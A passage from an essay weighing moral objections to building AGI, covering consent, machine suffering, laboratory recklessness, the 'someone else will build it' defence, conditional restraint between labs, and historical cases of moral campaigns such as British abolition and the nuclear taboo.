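One reader objected that the argument also applies to industrialisation, which changed billions of people's lives without their consent. He thought technological progress was a main cause of better living conditions. He also doubted that one builder's values would win. If Google built an AGI that did only what Google wanted, another company could sell one that did what its customers wanted, and they would buy that instead. And if inventing things counts as aggression, any country could use a rival's inventions as an excuse to attack first.

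Yet this reader also wanted AGI to come more slowly, for reasons that don't apply to steam engines. He thought police forces and armies would have to rely on AI to keep up with criminals and enemies, and would risk a coup if they couldn't trust it. He also thought the world would gain fairly little from having AGI some months sooner.

The essayist replied that he had mostly been thinking of a sudden leap in which one builder takes everything. He also pointed out a difference from earlier technology, which is that obedient machines can't mutiny the way soldiers can.

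Someone with a large number of obedient AGIs would not need anyone's cooperation. A factory owner in 1850 could get rich without asking anyone's permission, but he still needed workers, who could strike and eventually vote.

The argument therefore depends on how fast AGI arrives and how few people control it. If a dozen companies sold AGIs of similar strength, the first premise would be false, and the objection would be about as strong as the one against railways. It is less clear whether the objection would lapse if countries cooperated better. The author thinks they don't yet cooperate well enough to manage the change together, which suggests that they could one day. But he ends by saying people aren't ready to hand over control of their future, "and perhaps we may never be". If he means that no amount of cooperation would be enough, he wants a permanent ban.

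### Minds that might suffer

So far the possible victims have all been human. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger is concerned about the machines. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argued roughly as follows:

1. Some future machines may be conscious and suffer, possibly in enormous numbers. (Empirical)
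2. Nobody has a good theory of consciousness or of suffering, so nobody can calculate the risk. (Empirical)
3. It is wrong to risk a vast and irrevocable increase in suffering without very good reasons. (Moral)
4. So it is wrong to run that risk until people understand it much better.

Metzinger also assumes that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. Someone who rejects this might accept a few suffering machines for the sake of a billion happy ones. He worries that companies will have a motive to make machines suffer, since a system that badly wants to escape some state may learn faster.

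*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects that Metzinger's argument is unsound and rests on a category error. Nagataki, who reviewed the paper, took its main complaint to be that Metzinger mixes facts with speculation, and that speculation about concepts can't justify a demand for real action.

Metzinger (2025), in *Applied ethics*, treats uncertainty about machine consciousness as a reason for caution. He cites the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who argue that people should take into account even a risk well below 0.1 per cent, and that the chance of some AI system being conscious by 2030 is well above that. Critics are right that this estimate is speculative, since nobody can measure the chance, but it is also speculative to be sure that machines won't suffer.

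Metzinger himself raised a harder problem for the ban. To learn how to avoid making a suffering machine, scientists may have to do the research that produces the first one. He hopes to avoid this problem by identifying necessary conditions for suffering. One is that the system is conscious, and another is that it has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own. If engineers can reliably block any one of these conditions, the machine can't suffer.

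He also sees no necessary link between intelligence and consciousness, so engineers might build a highly intelligent machine that feels nothing or a much less intelligent one that suffers intensely. His ban would therefore stop AGI only if its builders knew they risked making it conscious.

Peter Mawhorter of Wellesley College thinks the link is much closer. In *The Hypocrisy of "AI Alignment" Talk* (2025), he argues that anything able to reason, make complex plans on its own and discuss them with us is sentient on any sensible definition. He concludes that people who promise that AGI will do all our work are advocating slavery, whether they realise it or not. Programming the machines to enjoy serving us would be just as bad, he says, because we would have chosen to make them that way.

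His argument relies too heavily on his definition, because nobody knows whether planning and talking require feeling. But if he is right about sentience, his conclusion is hard to reject.

Metzinger's ban is an unusually clear readiness objection because it includes a review date, which the *Statement on Superintelligence* lacks. He said that governments might lift the ban before 2050 if knowledge improved, or extend it if it didn't. Mawhorter objects to owning AGI, however much people learn about it. He says he would welcome AIs as comrades, so setting the machines free would resolve his objection, but few companies would spend billions of dollars on a machine that was free to leave.

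### Recklessness and hubris

A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still behaved badly, and his neighbours will think less of him. Some people object to AGI laboratories in the same way:

1. The leaders of these companies believe that AGI could kill everyone. (Empirical)
2. They are building it without being able to show that it won't. (Empirical)
3. Only a reckless or arrogant person would do that. (Moral)
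4. It is wrong to do what only a reckless or arrogant person would do. (Moral)

Häggström defends the first premise by citing the leaders' own statements. Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Amodei once put the risk at 10 to 25 per cent. In May 2023 both signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Since ignorance of the risk can't explain their conduct, Häggström looks for other explanations, including commercial pressure, a macho belief that "we can handle it", and the conviction that humanity will be safer if their own company builds AGI first. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. Häggström adds that explaining the leaders' conduct doesn't excuse it.

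He compares them with the physicists of the Manhattan Project, who wondered whether the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the possibility and judged it very unlikely, but wrote that further work was "highly desirable". The people in charge went ahead with the test in July 1945 without knowing, as we do now, that the atmosphere couldn't have caught fire.

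Virtue ethicists, who judge acts by the character they express, can explain what is wrong with exposing people to a risk without their consent, even if the harm never occurs. Rosalind Hursthouse argued in a 1991 article on abortion that people can act within their rights and still act callously or selfishly. A laboratory might likewise behave badly without breaking any law or violating anyone's rights.

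Arrogance in AGI's makers does not by itself make building it wrong, because good and bad people often do the same thing. A vain surgeon, for example, may be right to operate. If AGI were safe, its makers' arrogance would be little more than unpleasant. An objector could reply, correctly, that a vain surgeon is less likely to ask for a second opinion, but she would then be using his character to estimate the danger. She could also say that recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, but then she would first have to show that the risk is unjustified.

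In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German philosopher Hans Jonas argued that modern technology had given people the power to end human life, and that older moral rules were no longer enough because they mostly concerned neighbours and contemporaries. He said people should act so that genuine human life could continue on Earth, and should give a forecast of disaster more weight than a forecast of bliss. Jonas thought that people may gamble with their own lives but not with the existence of humanity. He allowed that a statesman might take a terrible gamble to avert a catastrophe, but not to make a tolerable life better.

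Jonas's objection then depends on what AGI is for. He would forbid the gamble if people want AGI in order to become richer. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström cites, would accept a 2 per cent risk of extinction from AI, partly because AI might save us from the many other things that threaten to wipe us out. If humanity is in danger with or without AGI, a rule against staking its existence doesn't settle whether to build AGI.

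If developers could show that AGI was safe, the charge of recklessness would no longer apply. Showing this would only partly answer the objection based on Jonas's rule, because he wanted human life to remain genuine as well as to continue, and a safe AGI might leave people alive with nothing worthwhile to do. Some objectors also think it is hubris for people to make minds at all, whether or not humanity is ready.

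### The people who would die waiting

Supporters of faster development answer all the objections about consent by arguing that AGI might have saved some of the people who will die during a delay, and that those people didn't agree to the delay either.

The usual answer is that you need people's permission to do something to them, but not to leave them alone. Philippa Foot illustrated the difference in the 1980s with two rescues. In one, you are driving to save five people from the tide and can't stop to help someone in trouble elsewhere. In the other, you can reach the five only by driving over a man trapped on the road. Most people think you may leave the first person to die but not kill the second. If they are right, it is harder for a laboratory to justify endangering people than failing to cure them.

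In 1975 James Rachels denied that killing is in itself worse than letting die. He described two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same to his, finds that the boy has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith, which Rachels took as support for his view. But Jones wanted the boy dead and could easily have saved him. A laboratory that holds back from building AGI doesn't want anyone to die, and doesn't know whether building it would save anyone.

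The distinction also supports some kinds of restraint better than others. An engineer who declines to build AGI only fails to help, but a government that bans it stops other people from helping, which is more like blocking the road to the beach. Blocking help can still be right, as when police stop an ambulance from driving through a crowded playground, but the government has to show that the danger is real, because it can't claim that it did nothing.

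Contractualists might even side with the people who can't wait. Suppose a woman of thirty has a disease that will almost certainly kill her within a year unless AGI is launched and produces a cure, but the launch would expose her healthy neighbour to a 10 per cent chance of death. If people can object only on their own behalf, and whoever faces the larger burden has the stronger objection, hers is stronger. Contractualists who judge a choice by each person's risks before the outcome is known are especially likely to agree, because they can give a known victim priority over unknown ones. Korbinian Rüger finds that priority troubling and rejects Johann Frick's argument for it.

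The neighbour could answer that his complaint is about what the laboratory would do to him, whereas hers is about a disease. Kumar thinks people can object to a kind of conduct apart from its consequences, so a contractualist can take this answer seriously. The answer works only if causing harm is worse than allowing it.

Foot's driver has no time to consult the man on the road, but a laboratory that takes years to build AGI has time to ask both the woman and her neighbour. Most people have something in common with both, since they would share the danger and might one day need the cure.

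## The reply that someone else will build it anyway

Imagine that a laboratory asked everyone on Earth for permission to build AGI, and most people refused. Its directors might go ahead regardless, because they believe that a rival would build AGI anyway and that stopping would therefore protect nobody. Their argument would run roughly as follows:

1. If we refrain, others will build AGI just as soon and no more carefully. (Empirical)
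2. It is wrong to do something only if it makes things worse than they would otherwise have been. (Moral)
3. So it is not wrong for us to build AGI.

Many developers go further and claim that others would build it less carefully. If so, restraint does harm, and people who want AGI to go well should help to build it. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) thinks this is an important argument. He expects rich developers with dubious goals to carry on more or less unhindered, so he doesn't want developers with better intentions to hold back too much. In a footnote, he compares the debate to the one among American physicists in the Second World War, who thought the good guys should get the atomic bomb before the Nazis.

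That comparison should worry him. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had captured papers showing that Germany was far from building a bomb, and Germany surrendered two months before the first American test. The physicists no longer had a rival to beat, but nearly all of them kept working.

### How much one departure changes

A laboratory can rarely replace everything a person does. Suppose a researcher who contributes 0.1 per cent of the world's progress towards AGI resigns. Her replacement takes months to learn the job, and he has left his own job, perhaps at another AI company. If all these job changes make up for 80 per cent of her work, her resignation reduces progress by 0.02 per cent (0.1 × 0.2). If AGI was ten years away, it will now arrive about seventeen and a half hours later.

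Jonathan Glover (1975) warned in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* against judging an act by comparing it with the size of the whole problem. A person who saves one life in a famine has done something important, even though the famine goes on.

In the earlier example, ten more years of safety work would reduce the chance of killing everyone from 10 per cent to 9. If the risk falls steadily, a delay of seventeen and a half hours cuts it by two in a million. With eight billion people alive, that saves 16,000 lives on average. But about 124,000 people will die of ordinary causes during those hours, and a successful AGI might have saved many of them. So even a delay this short is large enough to matter, but whether it is good depends on the same disputes about risk and value as before.

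An average effect can also come from many actions that change nothing and a few that change a lot. One extra vote usually doesn't change who wins an election, but occasionally it does. If a laboratory would cancel a project once 100 of its researchers refused to work on it, the first 99 refusals would achieve nothing without one more. A researcher who thinks there is a 1 in 500 chance that exactly 99 colleagues will refuse should estimate that her own refusal has the same chance of stopping the project.

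Someone with scarce skills also delays AGI more by leaving. If she contributes 1 per cent of progress and others can make up for only a fifth of that, AGI arrives about a month late. If a company responsible for 20 per cent of progress closed and its rivals made up for 80 per cent of that, the delay would be about five months. "Someone else will do it" is therefore a weaker excuse for a chief executive than for a junior engineer.

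People also copy one another. Glover thought that a scientist who takes a job in chemical weapons makes such work slightly more respectable among his colleagues, and that one who refuses on principle makes it slightly less so. He called this effect a spiral when it feeds on itself, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Nobody can say in advance how many resignations would start a spiral at an AGI laboratory, or whether any number would. Still, in Glover's words, "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

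### When the careful people leave first

The researcher in the example might also have been the person who asked for another month of testing. If people resign because they are worried about safety, those who stay will on average be less worried, and their replacements will be people who were happy to take the job.

On the figures above, the delay caused by her leaving lowers the risk by 0.0002 percentage points. If her presence had been lowering it by even 0.001 points, her leaving does five times as much harm as good. Employees who only make the models more capable cannot use this defence, so the reply is weaker for them.

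Nobody can measure a thousandth of a percentage point of risk, so an employee has to guess how much safer she makes the laboratory, and her salary gives her a reason to overestimate. Glover considered a scientist who takes the weapons job intending to work as slowly as he can without getting sacked. Glover doubted that a person could lie at work every day without becoming dishonest elsewhere. A safety researcher can avoid that problem by saying openly what she thinks, but only if the company lets her.

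### Whether only the difference counts

Even if an engineer's departure made no difference, that might not make it permissible to stay. Glover noticed that the same reasoning would excuse anyone who worked as a hired killer, since somebody else will always be willing to take the job.

He nevertheless found the argument hard to reject, because he judged acts by their consequences. People often answer it by asking "what if everyone did that?", but the philosopher David Lyons had argued that anyone who asks this must describe the act fully. If every scientist took a weapons job whenever an equally good scientist would otherwise have taken it, there would be just as many weapons as before.

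So Glover looked for consequences the scientist had missed. If the scientist refused the job, he might find more useful research, and he could campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Glover thought such effects usually gave good reasons to refuse, but an obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might be justified in accepting. Glover therefore accepted the moral premise and mostly argued that people are too quick to believe the empirical one.

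Glover was harder on people who say that their contribution is too small to notice. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. When they return a week later, they feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No bandit does any villager noticeable harm, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. An engineer therefore can't excuse herself by pointing out that thousands of others are helping. But the example assumes that no one replaces a bandit who stays at home, so his absence saves the villagers a hundred beans.

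Derek Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, denied that each participant is responsible for a fixed share of the total. He first considered the difference each person makes, which for our researcher is 0.02 per cent, not 0.1. But he also thought an act could be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. In one of his cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, so if only the difference each person makes counts, neither has done anything wrong.

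Two laboratories that finish AGI in the same week would be in the position of the two gunmen. Parfit's answer works less well if many others are ready to replace them, because he held that people harm someone together only if the harm would not have happened had they all acted differently. On that view, if a hundred other companies were ready to take over the moment today's leaders stopped, the leaders would escape blame. But few companies have the money, chips and staff to take over quickly.

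It is also unclear how much blame each person should get. In *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, Shrader-Frechette (1987) objected that Parfit assumed it was easy to assign responsibility for individual acts when considering only the effects of a whole set of acts. In another of Parfit's cases, a thousand torturers each turn up the current by an imperceptible amount on a thousand victims. The philosopher Jeff McMahan told the New Statesman that Parfit's solution was open to dispute, and the magazine asked whether a torturer who puts one victim in agony by himself is really doing nothing worse than each of the thousand. Anyone who objects to building AGI faces the same difficulty in assigning blame to everyone from the head of a laboratory to the electrician who wires its data centre.

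Parfit later changed his mind, writing in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), that the mistake had been his and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together. Objectors who quote him against the laboratories should mention this change. But the case of the two gunmen is still as puzzling as it was, and most people remain sure that both did wrong.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz offered another explanation in *Complicity* (2000). He discussed the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which more than a thousand planes took part and each crew added almost nothing to the firestorm. He argued that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, whether or not they make any difference. On this view, an engineer who helps to build AGI can't excuse herself by saying that someone else would do her job if she didn't.

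Kutz's principle still doesn't settle whether the group is doing anything wrong. It also fits an engineer better than a chip maker, who may only want to sell chips and not care how the buyer uses them.

### Clean hands

So far the engineer has claimed only that leaving would do no good. She might also claim that leaving would make a catastrophe more likely, and if she is right, it is harder to tell her to resign. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a traveller who arrives in a South American town as soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen of them if the traveller shoots one himself.

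Williams thought it was not obvious that the traveller should accept, because what a person does himself matters as well as how things turn out. Glover replied that a man who refuses in order to protect his integrity lets other people die for it. He recalled a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel tries to pull a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire with an onion, the one thing she ever gave away. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them off, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks and she falls back in.

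The laboratories' position differs from the traveller's in at least two ways. The traveller knows what the captain will do, whereas a laboratory is only guessing that its rivals would be more careless. The traveller also doesn't bring more soldiers into the square by accepting the offer, whereas another well-funded laboratory gives the others a reason to hurry.

### What the developers say

Anthropic gives a version of this reply in *Claude’s Constitution*, its 2026 document on how it wants its AI model Claude to behave. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers focused on safety to be at the frontier than to leave it to others. But it also says that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably proceed with more caution, less commercial pressure and more attention to whether AI systems matter morally. It calls its strategy a bet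 that taking part in AI development is better than abstaining.

Carlsmith wrote significant parts of the document, and Karnofsky, who argued in 2023 that humanity wasn't ready, also contributed. So not everyone who builds these systems rejects the readiness objection.

When Carlsmith explained why he was joining Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, he accepted most of the case against building AGI. He put the probability that the technology will destroy humanity's entire future in double digits. He thought no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone, and that no developer, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He wrote of his new job, "This is not a game humanity is ready to play," and he didn't think the benefits currently justified the danger.

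He concluded that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence was that someone else might build it instead. If that empirical premise is false, then by his own account nothing justifies the work.

Carlsmith defended Anthropic by arguing that a leading laboratory can do some kinds of good more easily than outsiders can. It can show the industry how to test for danger, publish credible evidence of what it finds and support regulation. He felt worse about an AI industry without Anthropic than about the present one. But he was less sure than he would have liked that the company does more good than harm, since it also speeds up the race. He also thought a person could be right to work on safety at a company that was harmful overall, as long as their own work did good. Kutz would probably say that such a person still shares responsibility for what the company does.

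Carlsmith listed several ways he might be fooling himself. Colleagues might change his views, his salary and shares might bias him, and outsiders might take his arrival as an endorsement. Publishing his doubts beforehand reduces the last danger but can't remove it, because most people will hear only that another well-known person worried about AI has joined.

### Inevitable for whom?

Each laboratory may be right that the others won't stop just because it does, but it doesn't follow that AGI will arrive whatever they all do. When the front rows at a football match stand up, everyone behind them has to stand to see. Anyone who sits down alone loses their view, but if everyone sat down, they could all see just as well.

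Kurzweil called these technologies inevitable, and Amodei used the same word for humanity's passage through them. But building AGI, at least with today's methods, takes a deliberate effort with rare chips, enormous data centres and billions of dollars. Governments could restrict all of these resources if they agreed to. They may never agree, but their failure to choose restraint wouldn't prove that it was impossible.

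Even if AGI is certain to arrive one day, building it this decade can still be wrong, just as murder is wrong even though the victim would have died eventually.

Developers also say that competition leaves them little choice. English law has rejected this kind of excuse even from people under much greater pressure than a company that fears losing its customers. In 1987 the House of Lords ruled that a person who kills an innocent victim is guilty of murder even if someone threatened to kill him unless he did it.

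Carlsmith could fairly answer that he defends taking part on the grounds that it makes catastrophe less likely, not on the grounds of pressure. This is closer to a plea of necessity. English judges accepted such a plea in 2000, when surgeons wanted to separate conjoined twins. The operation would kill the weaker girl, but without it both would probably have died within months. However, the hospital asked the court before it operated, whereas AGI laboratories decide for themselves whether their work is necessary.

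Anthropic doesn't treat its circumstances as an excuse, writing, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless." It is hard to see what that responsibility would mean if AGI caused human extinction, since nobody would be left to hold the company to it.

### "I will stop if you do"

A developer who would rather nobody built AGI yet, but thinks stopping alone is useless, can practice conditional restraint by offering to stop if the others do. Carlsmith supports a version in which countries and companies make sure nobody develops superintelligence until people understand far better how to do so safely.

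If a company is building AGI only because its rivals will, it should welcome a reliable agreement under which they all stop. A company that refuses such an agreement has some other reason for building AGI.

Accepting the offer takes trust as well as sincerity. Suppose a laboratory's directors score the possible outcomes like this, where higher is better:

| | The rival stops | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
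| We stop | 10 | 0 |
| We build | 6 | 3 |

Suppose a lab's directors give a score of 10 to the outcome where nobody builds AGI, 6 to the one where only they build it, 3 to the one where both they and a rival do, and 0 to the one where only the rival does. If q is the probability that the rival will stop, their average score is 10q if they stop and 6q + 3(1 − q) if they build. Stopping is better when q is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The directors should therefore keep building if they think there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival will stop, and stop if they think the chance is 60 per cent. Since their values are the same in both cases, an objector who wants to change what they do should help them find out what the rival is doing instead of arguing with them about ethics.

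Conditional restraint therefore turns a moral claim into a problem of verification. Both sides already agree that it would be better if nobody built AGI yet. Each needs a way to check that the other is not building it, perhaps by letting inspectors count chips and measure data centres' electricity use. Such checks could reveal a large training run, but would be much less likely to reveal a few researchers quietly improving the methods.

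Verification isn't enough if the directors would secretly like to win. If the 6 in the table were 12, building would score better than stopping, however certain they were that the rival would stop. Inspectors could confirm that the rival had stopped, but the directors would still have reason to build. A penalty would also be needed, and taking 6 points off for building alone would restore the original table.

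A company that kept building while its rivals honoured a pause would also be taking advantage of them. Glover thought it was unfair to stop pushing a car that others are pushing, because they then have to push harder, but he saw no such unfairness in failing to vote. Pomona College's lecture notes *Making No Difference* (2021) include the reply that a person can be unfair without burdening anyone. The company would be acting unfairly on either view, because it would burden its rivals by taking their customers and endangering their lives.

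A promise to stop if others do can also be worthless. If "others" means every company in every country, one small firm that keeps building in an uncooperative state releases everyone else, so a company can make the promise knowing it will never have to stop. A sincere offer should therefore name the rivals that would have to stop and the evidence that would prove they had.

The promise also doesn't settle what to do if the rivals refuse. Carlsmith didn't think Anthropic should shut down alone now, but he thought a time might come when it should leave the race and turn to advocacy, or to safety research that it gave away. One reader asked what conditions would make that a good idea. Another asked whether the investors would replace Amodei with someone who would maximise profits, which would make the chief executive replaceable too. Someone replied that, as they understood it, a trust controlled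 three of the five board seats in late 2024, though a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change that. Carlsmith wrote that he wished he were more confident that Anthropic would drop out when the time came.

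## How moral objection has changed behaviour and technology before

People objected to profitable trades and powerful weapons long before anyone tried to build AGI, and they sometimes won. One example is bear-baiting, in which dogs attacked a chained bear in front of a paying crowd. An Englishwoman of the 1820s who thought it cruel could try to persuade the bear's owner to stop. She could help make the business so shameful that nobody respectable would work for him. Her neighbours could enforce a rule of their own by refusing to drink at any inn that held a fight. She could also give members of Parliament a reason to ban it, which they did in 1835.

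Someone who objects to bear-baiting needs the bear's owner to agree with her only if she relies on persuasion. Shame, a rule made by his neighbours, or the law can each stop him while he still thinks it is a fine old custom. So moral objections may achieve a good deal even if arguments rarely change people's minds.

### Arguments about lunch

Persuasion is the easiest of these routes to study by experiment, but the evidence from ethics professors is discouraging. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that ethicists are no better than other professors at giving to charity, answering students' emails or not stealing library books.

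*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) tested whether a class on the ethics of eating meat changes what students eat. Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, who is famous for his case for vegetarianism, expected the students to buy much less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

Researchers divided 1,332 students at a Californian university into two groups. One group read a ten-page article against eating meat, could watch a video with footage from factory farms, and discussed the subject for 50 minutes. The other group did the same with charitable giving. The researchers then obtained campus receipts for 495 of the students, so they didn't have to rely on what students said they ate. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the first group and stayed at 52 per cent in the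 second.

Every teaching assistant who led a discussion about meat was a vegetarian, so the students may have been copying someone they liked. Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that he thought social influence had probably mattered more than rational argument. The psychologist Nina Strohminger found it hard to believe that one day in class had made the difference, and thought another nudge might undo the change.

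Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer ran another study with teaching assistants who mostly ate meat, and showed the video to only half the students. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023) reports that the share of all purchases containing meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent among students who took the class, but stayed about the same among those who didn't. Meat purchases also fell among students whose assistants ate meat. Among students who weren't shown the video, the share fell from 30 to 25 per cent, which was barely statistically significant. The researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students they taught.

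Many students changed their opinions without changing what they ate. After the class, 54 per cent agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, up from 37 per cent. But 20 per cent of the purchases made by those who agreed contained meat, compared with 26 per cent for everyone else.

It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. At another Californian college, economics students who heard about meat's effects on the climate and their health bought less meat, but gradually returned to their old habits by the end of the year. In a later experiment with a similar lesson, students ate less meat and showed no sign of reverting over three years.

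Pamphlets have done worse than classes. *Changing Hearts and Plates* (Haile, Jalil and colleagues, 2021) tracked about 200,000 meals of 685 students who had been given a pamphlet about either factory farms or puppy breeders. It found no significant overall effect on how much meat the students bought, and could rule out a drop of 1.9 percentage points or more. It found small changes among men and among women, but these disappeared after two months. *Effectiveness of a theory informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) found that a film greatly changed what people intended to eat but not what they ate.

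Green, Smith and Mathur (2025), in *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, combined 41 randomised studies with about 87,000 participants. The average reduction in consumption was 0.07 standard deviations, or three to four percentage points for something people do about half the time. Appeals to animal welfare, the most purely moral kind, had less than half that effect. After a correction for researchers' tendency to publish only positive results, the overall average was 0.01, which is hard to distinguish from zero. A reviewer, Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, objected to the researchers' handling of missing data and their guesses at the size of some effects, so the exact figure is uncertain. But nobody who has measured behaviour carefully has found that arguments turn many people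 into vegetarians.

### From lunches to firms and states

A student choosing lunch faces about the easiest moral choice there is. The vegetarian dish is on the same counter, she doesn't need permission to order it, and nobody gains an advantage over her if she does. A company that gives up a product loses the revenue and may lose customers to a competitor, and its directors have to convince one another before they can act. If a good argument raises the share of students who order the vegetarian dish by a few percentage points, it will probably have less effect on a company, unless the company was already looking for a reason to stop.

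In politics, however, a few percentage points can be enough. If 4 people in 100 give up meat, the other 96 can go on eating it, but if support for a ban is at 48 per cent and 4 voters in 100 switch to supporting it, the ban passes and applies to everyone. People will also vote to ban things they buy. In 2018 nearly 63 per cent of Californian voters approved a law against selling eggs from caged hens, and many of them must have been buying those eggs.

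*Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem* summarises the 41 studies. In reply to its readers, Green said that many advocacy groups had moved from leaflets to campaigns aimed at companies and laws, and he thought they were right to do so.

### Britain against the slave trade

People who are horrified by something may still do nothing about it. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown describes people who learned about the Atlantic slave trade, called it evil and went on with their lives. The puzzle is why Britain acted against the trade.

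Parliament outlawed the British slave trade in 1807, while it was flourishing. British ships had recently been carrying 52 per cent of the slaves taken across the Atlantic, and British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar. The navy then spent sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave trading. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, Kaufmann and Pape estimated that the whole effort, including freeing Britain's own slaves, cost the country about 1.8 per cent of its national income a year, and that about 5,000 Britons died, mostly of disease. For comparison, rich countries in the late twentieth century gave about 0.23 per cent of their national income in aid without commercial conditions.

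Ships, diplomats and courts accounted for 0.05 per cent of national income. Most of the 1.8 per cent was trade that Britain gave up, so the total depends on how much of that trade it would otherwise have kept. Britain also paid slave owners £20 million in compensation after 1833. That was about 5 per cent of a year's GDP, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), and the Treasury didn't finish repaying the debt until 2015.

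The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain had sacrificed little, because slavery in the sugar islands was already declining and abolition suited British capitalists. Kaufmann and Pape call this theory discredited. Sugar production reached a record in 1805. By 1850 Britain's share of the world's sugar had fallen to 15 per cent, while its competitors went on buying slaves.

Kaufmann and Pape trace the abolitionists' motives to domestic reform rather than a selfless love of foreigners. Many abolitionists were Protestants from outside the established Church who wanted to root out corruption in English life and saw the slave trade as part of it. They succeeded at several points because one of the main political factions needed their votes, a bargain that Kaufmann and Pape call a "saintly logroll". Moral conviction still had to hold the campaign together once the country had to pay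 for it. The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, whose work Marginal Revolution summarises, studied the votes on whether to end the naval patrols and found that ideology best explained support for keeping them.

The patrols were less effective than their fame suggests. At their height they used more than 14 per cent of the fleet, and in total they freed about 150,000 people. But slavers kept changing flags, and between 1811 and 1850 they shipped about 525,000 people across the Atlantic every decade. The trade fell most after Brazil banned the import of slaves in 1850, under pressure from a British law that let the navy seize Brazilian slave ships. The abolitionists had not persuaded Brazilian planters, who kept the slaves they had until 1888.

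British abolitionists changed the law at home, and the navy, then the world's largest, imposed it abroad. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes the treaties that followed as one of the first international systems for enforcing a humanitarian norm, by military means if necessary. Other states often suspected that Britain wanted an excuse to control the seas, and disputes over searching ships helped worsen its relations with France. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* cites the campaign as a reason to use force sparingly, and few objectors have had that much force available to them.

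Joshua Cohen's claim that slavery's injustice helped to end it is consistent with part of this history, but injustice alone doesn't explain why Britain acted against the slave trade in 1807 and Brazil waited until 1850.

### The bomb nobody has dropped since 1945

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Fear of retaliation explains why the United States and the Soviet Union didn't attack each other, but it doesn't explain why the United States held back in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq, where its enemies had no nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that people had come to think of these weapons as abhorrent, and that this restrained leaders who might have found them useful. Some of those leaders resented this restraint. In March 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would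 somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons.

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested how strongly the American public objected to using nuclear weapons. They asked people to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria, and that the president could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles. When both were equally likely to work, only about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work, just over half preferred it.

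In 2017 Sagan and Valentino asked survey respondents to imagine a war with Iran in which a ground invasion would kill 20,000 American soldiers. A majority preferred to drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city and kill 100,000 civilians. A taboo is supposed to stop people from weighing costs and benefits at all, as the taboo on cannibalism does for most people, but these respondents weighed them readily. On this evidence, American presidents may have held back from using nuclear weapons because the weapons were seldom the best tool, or because they didn't want to set a precedent that others would follow.

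The surveys are stronger evidence against a nuclear taboo among the public than among the people who decide whether to use the weapons. Reid Pauly, in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), studied records of American war games from 1958 to 1972, in which officials and experts played the part of governments. The players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none. Survey respondents also face no consequences for their answers. The people who saw the film about meat meant to change their diet and didn't, and someone who approves of an imaginary strike might likewise recoil from a real one.

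Whatever explains the restraint, it covers using the weapons and not building them. Nine countries now own about 12,000 nuclear warheads.

### Biologists pause and resume

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until they understood the hazards better. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

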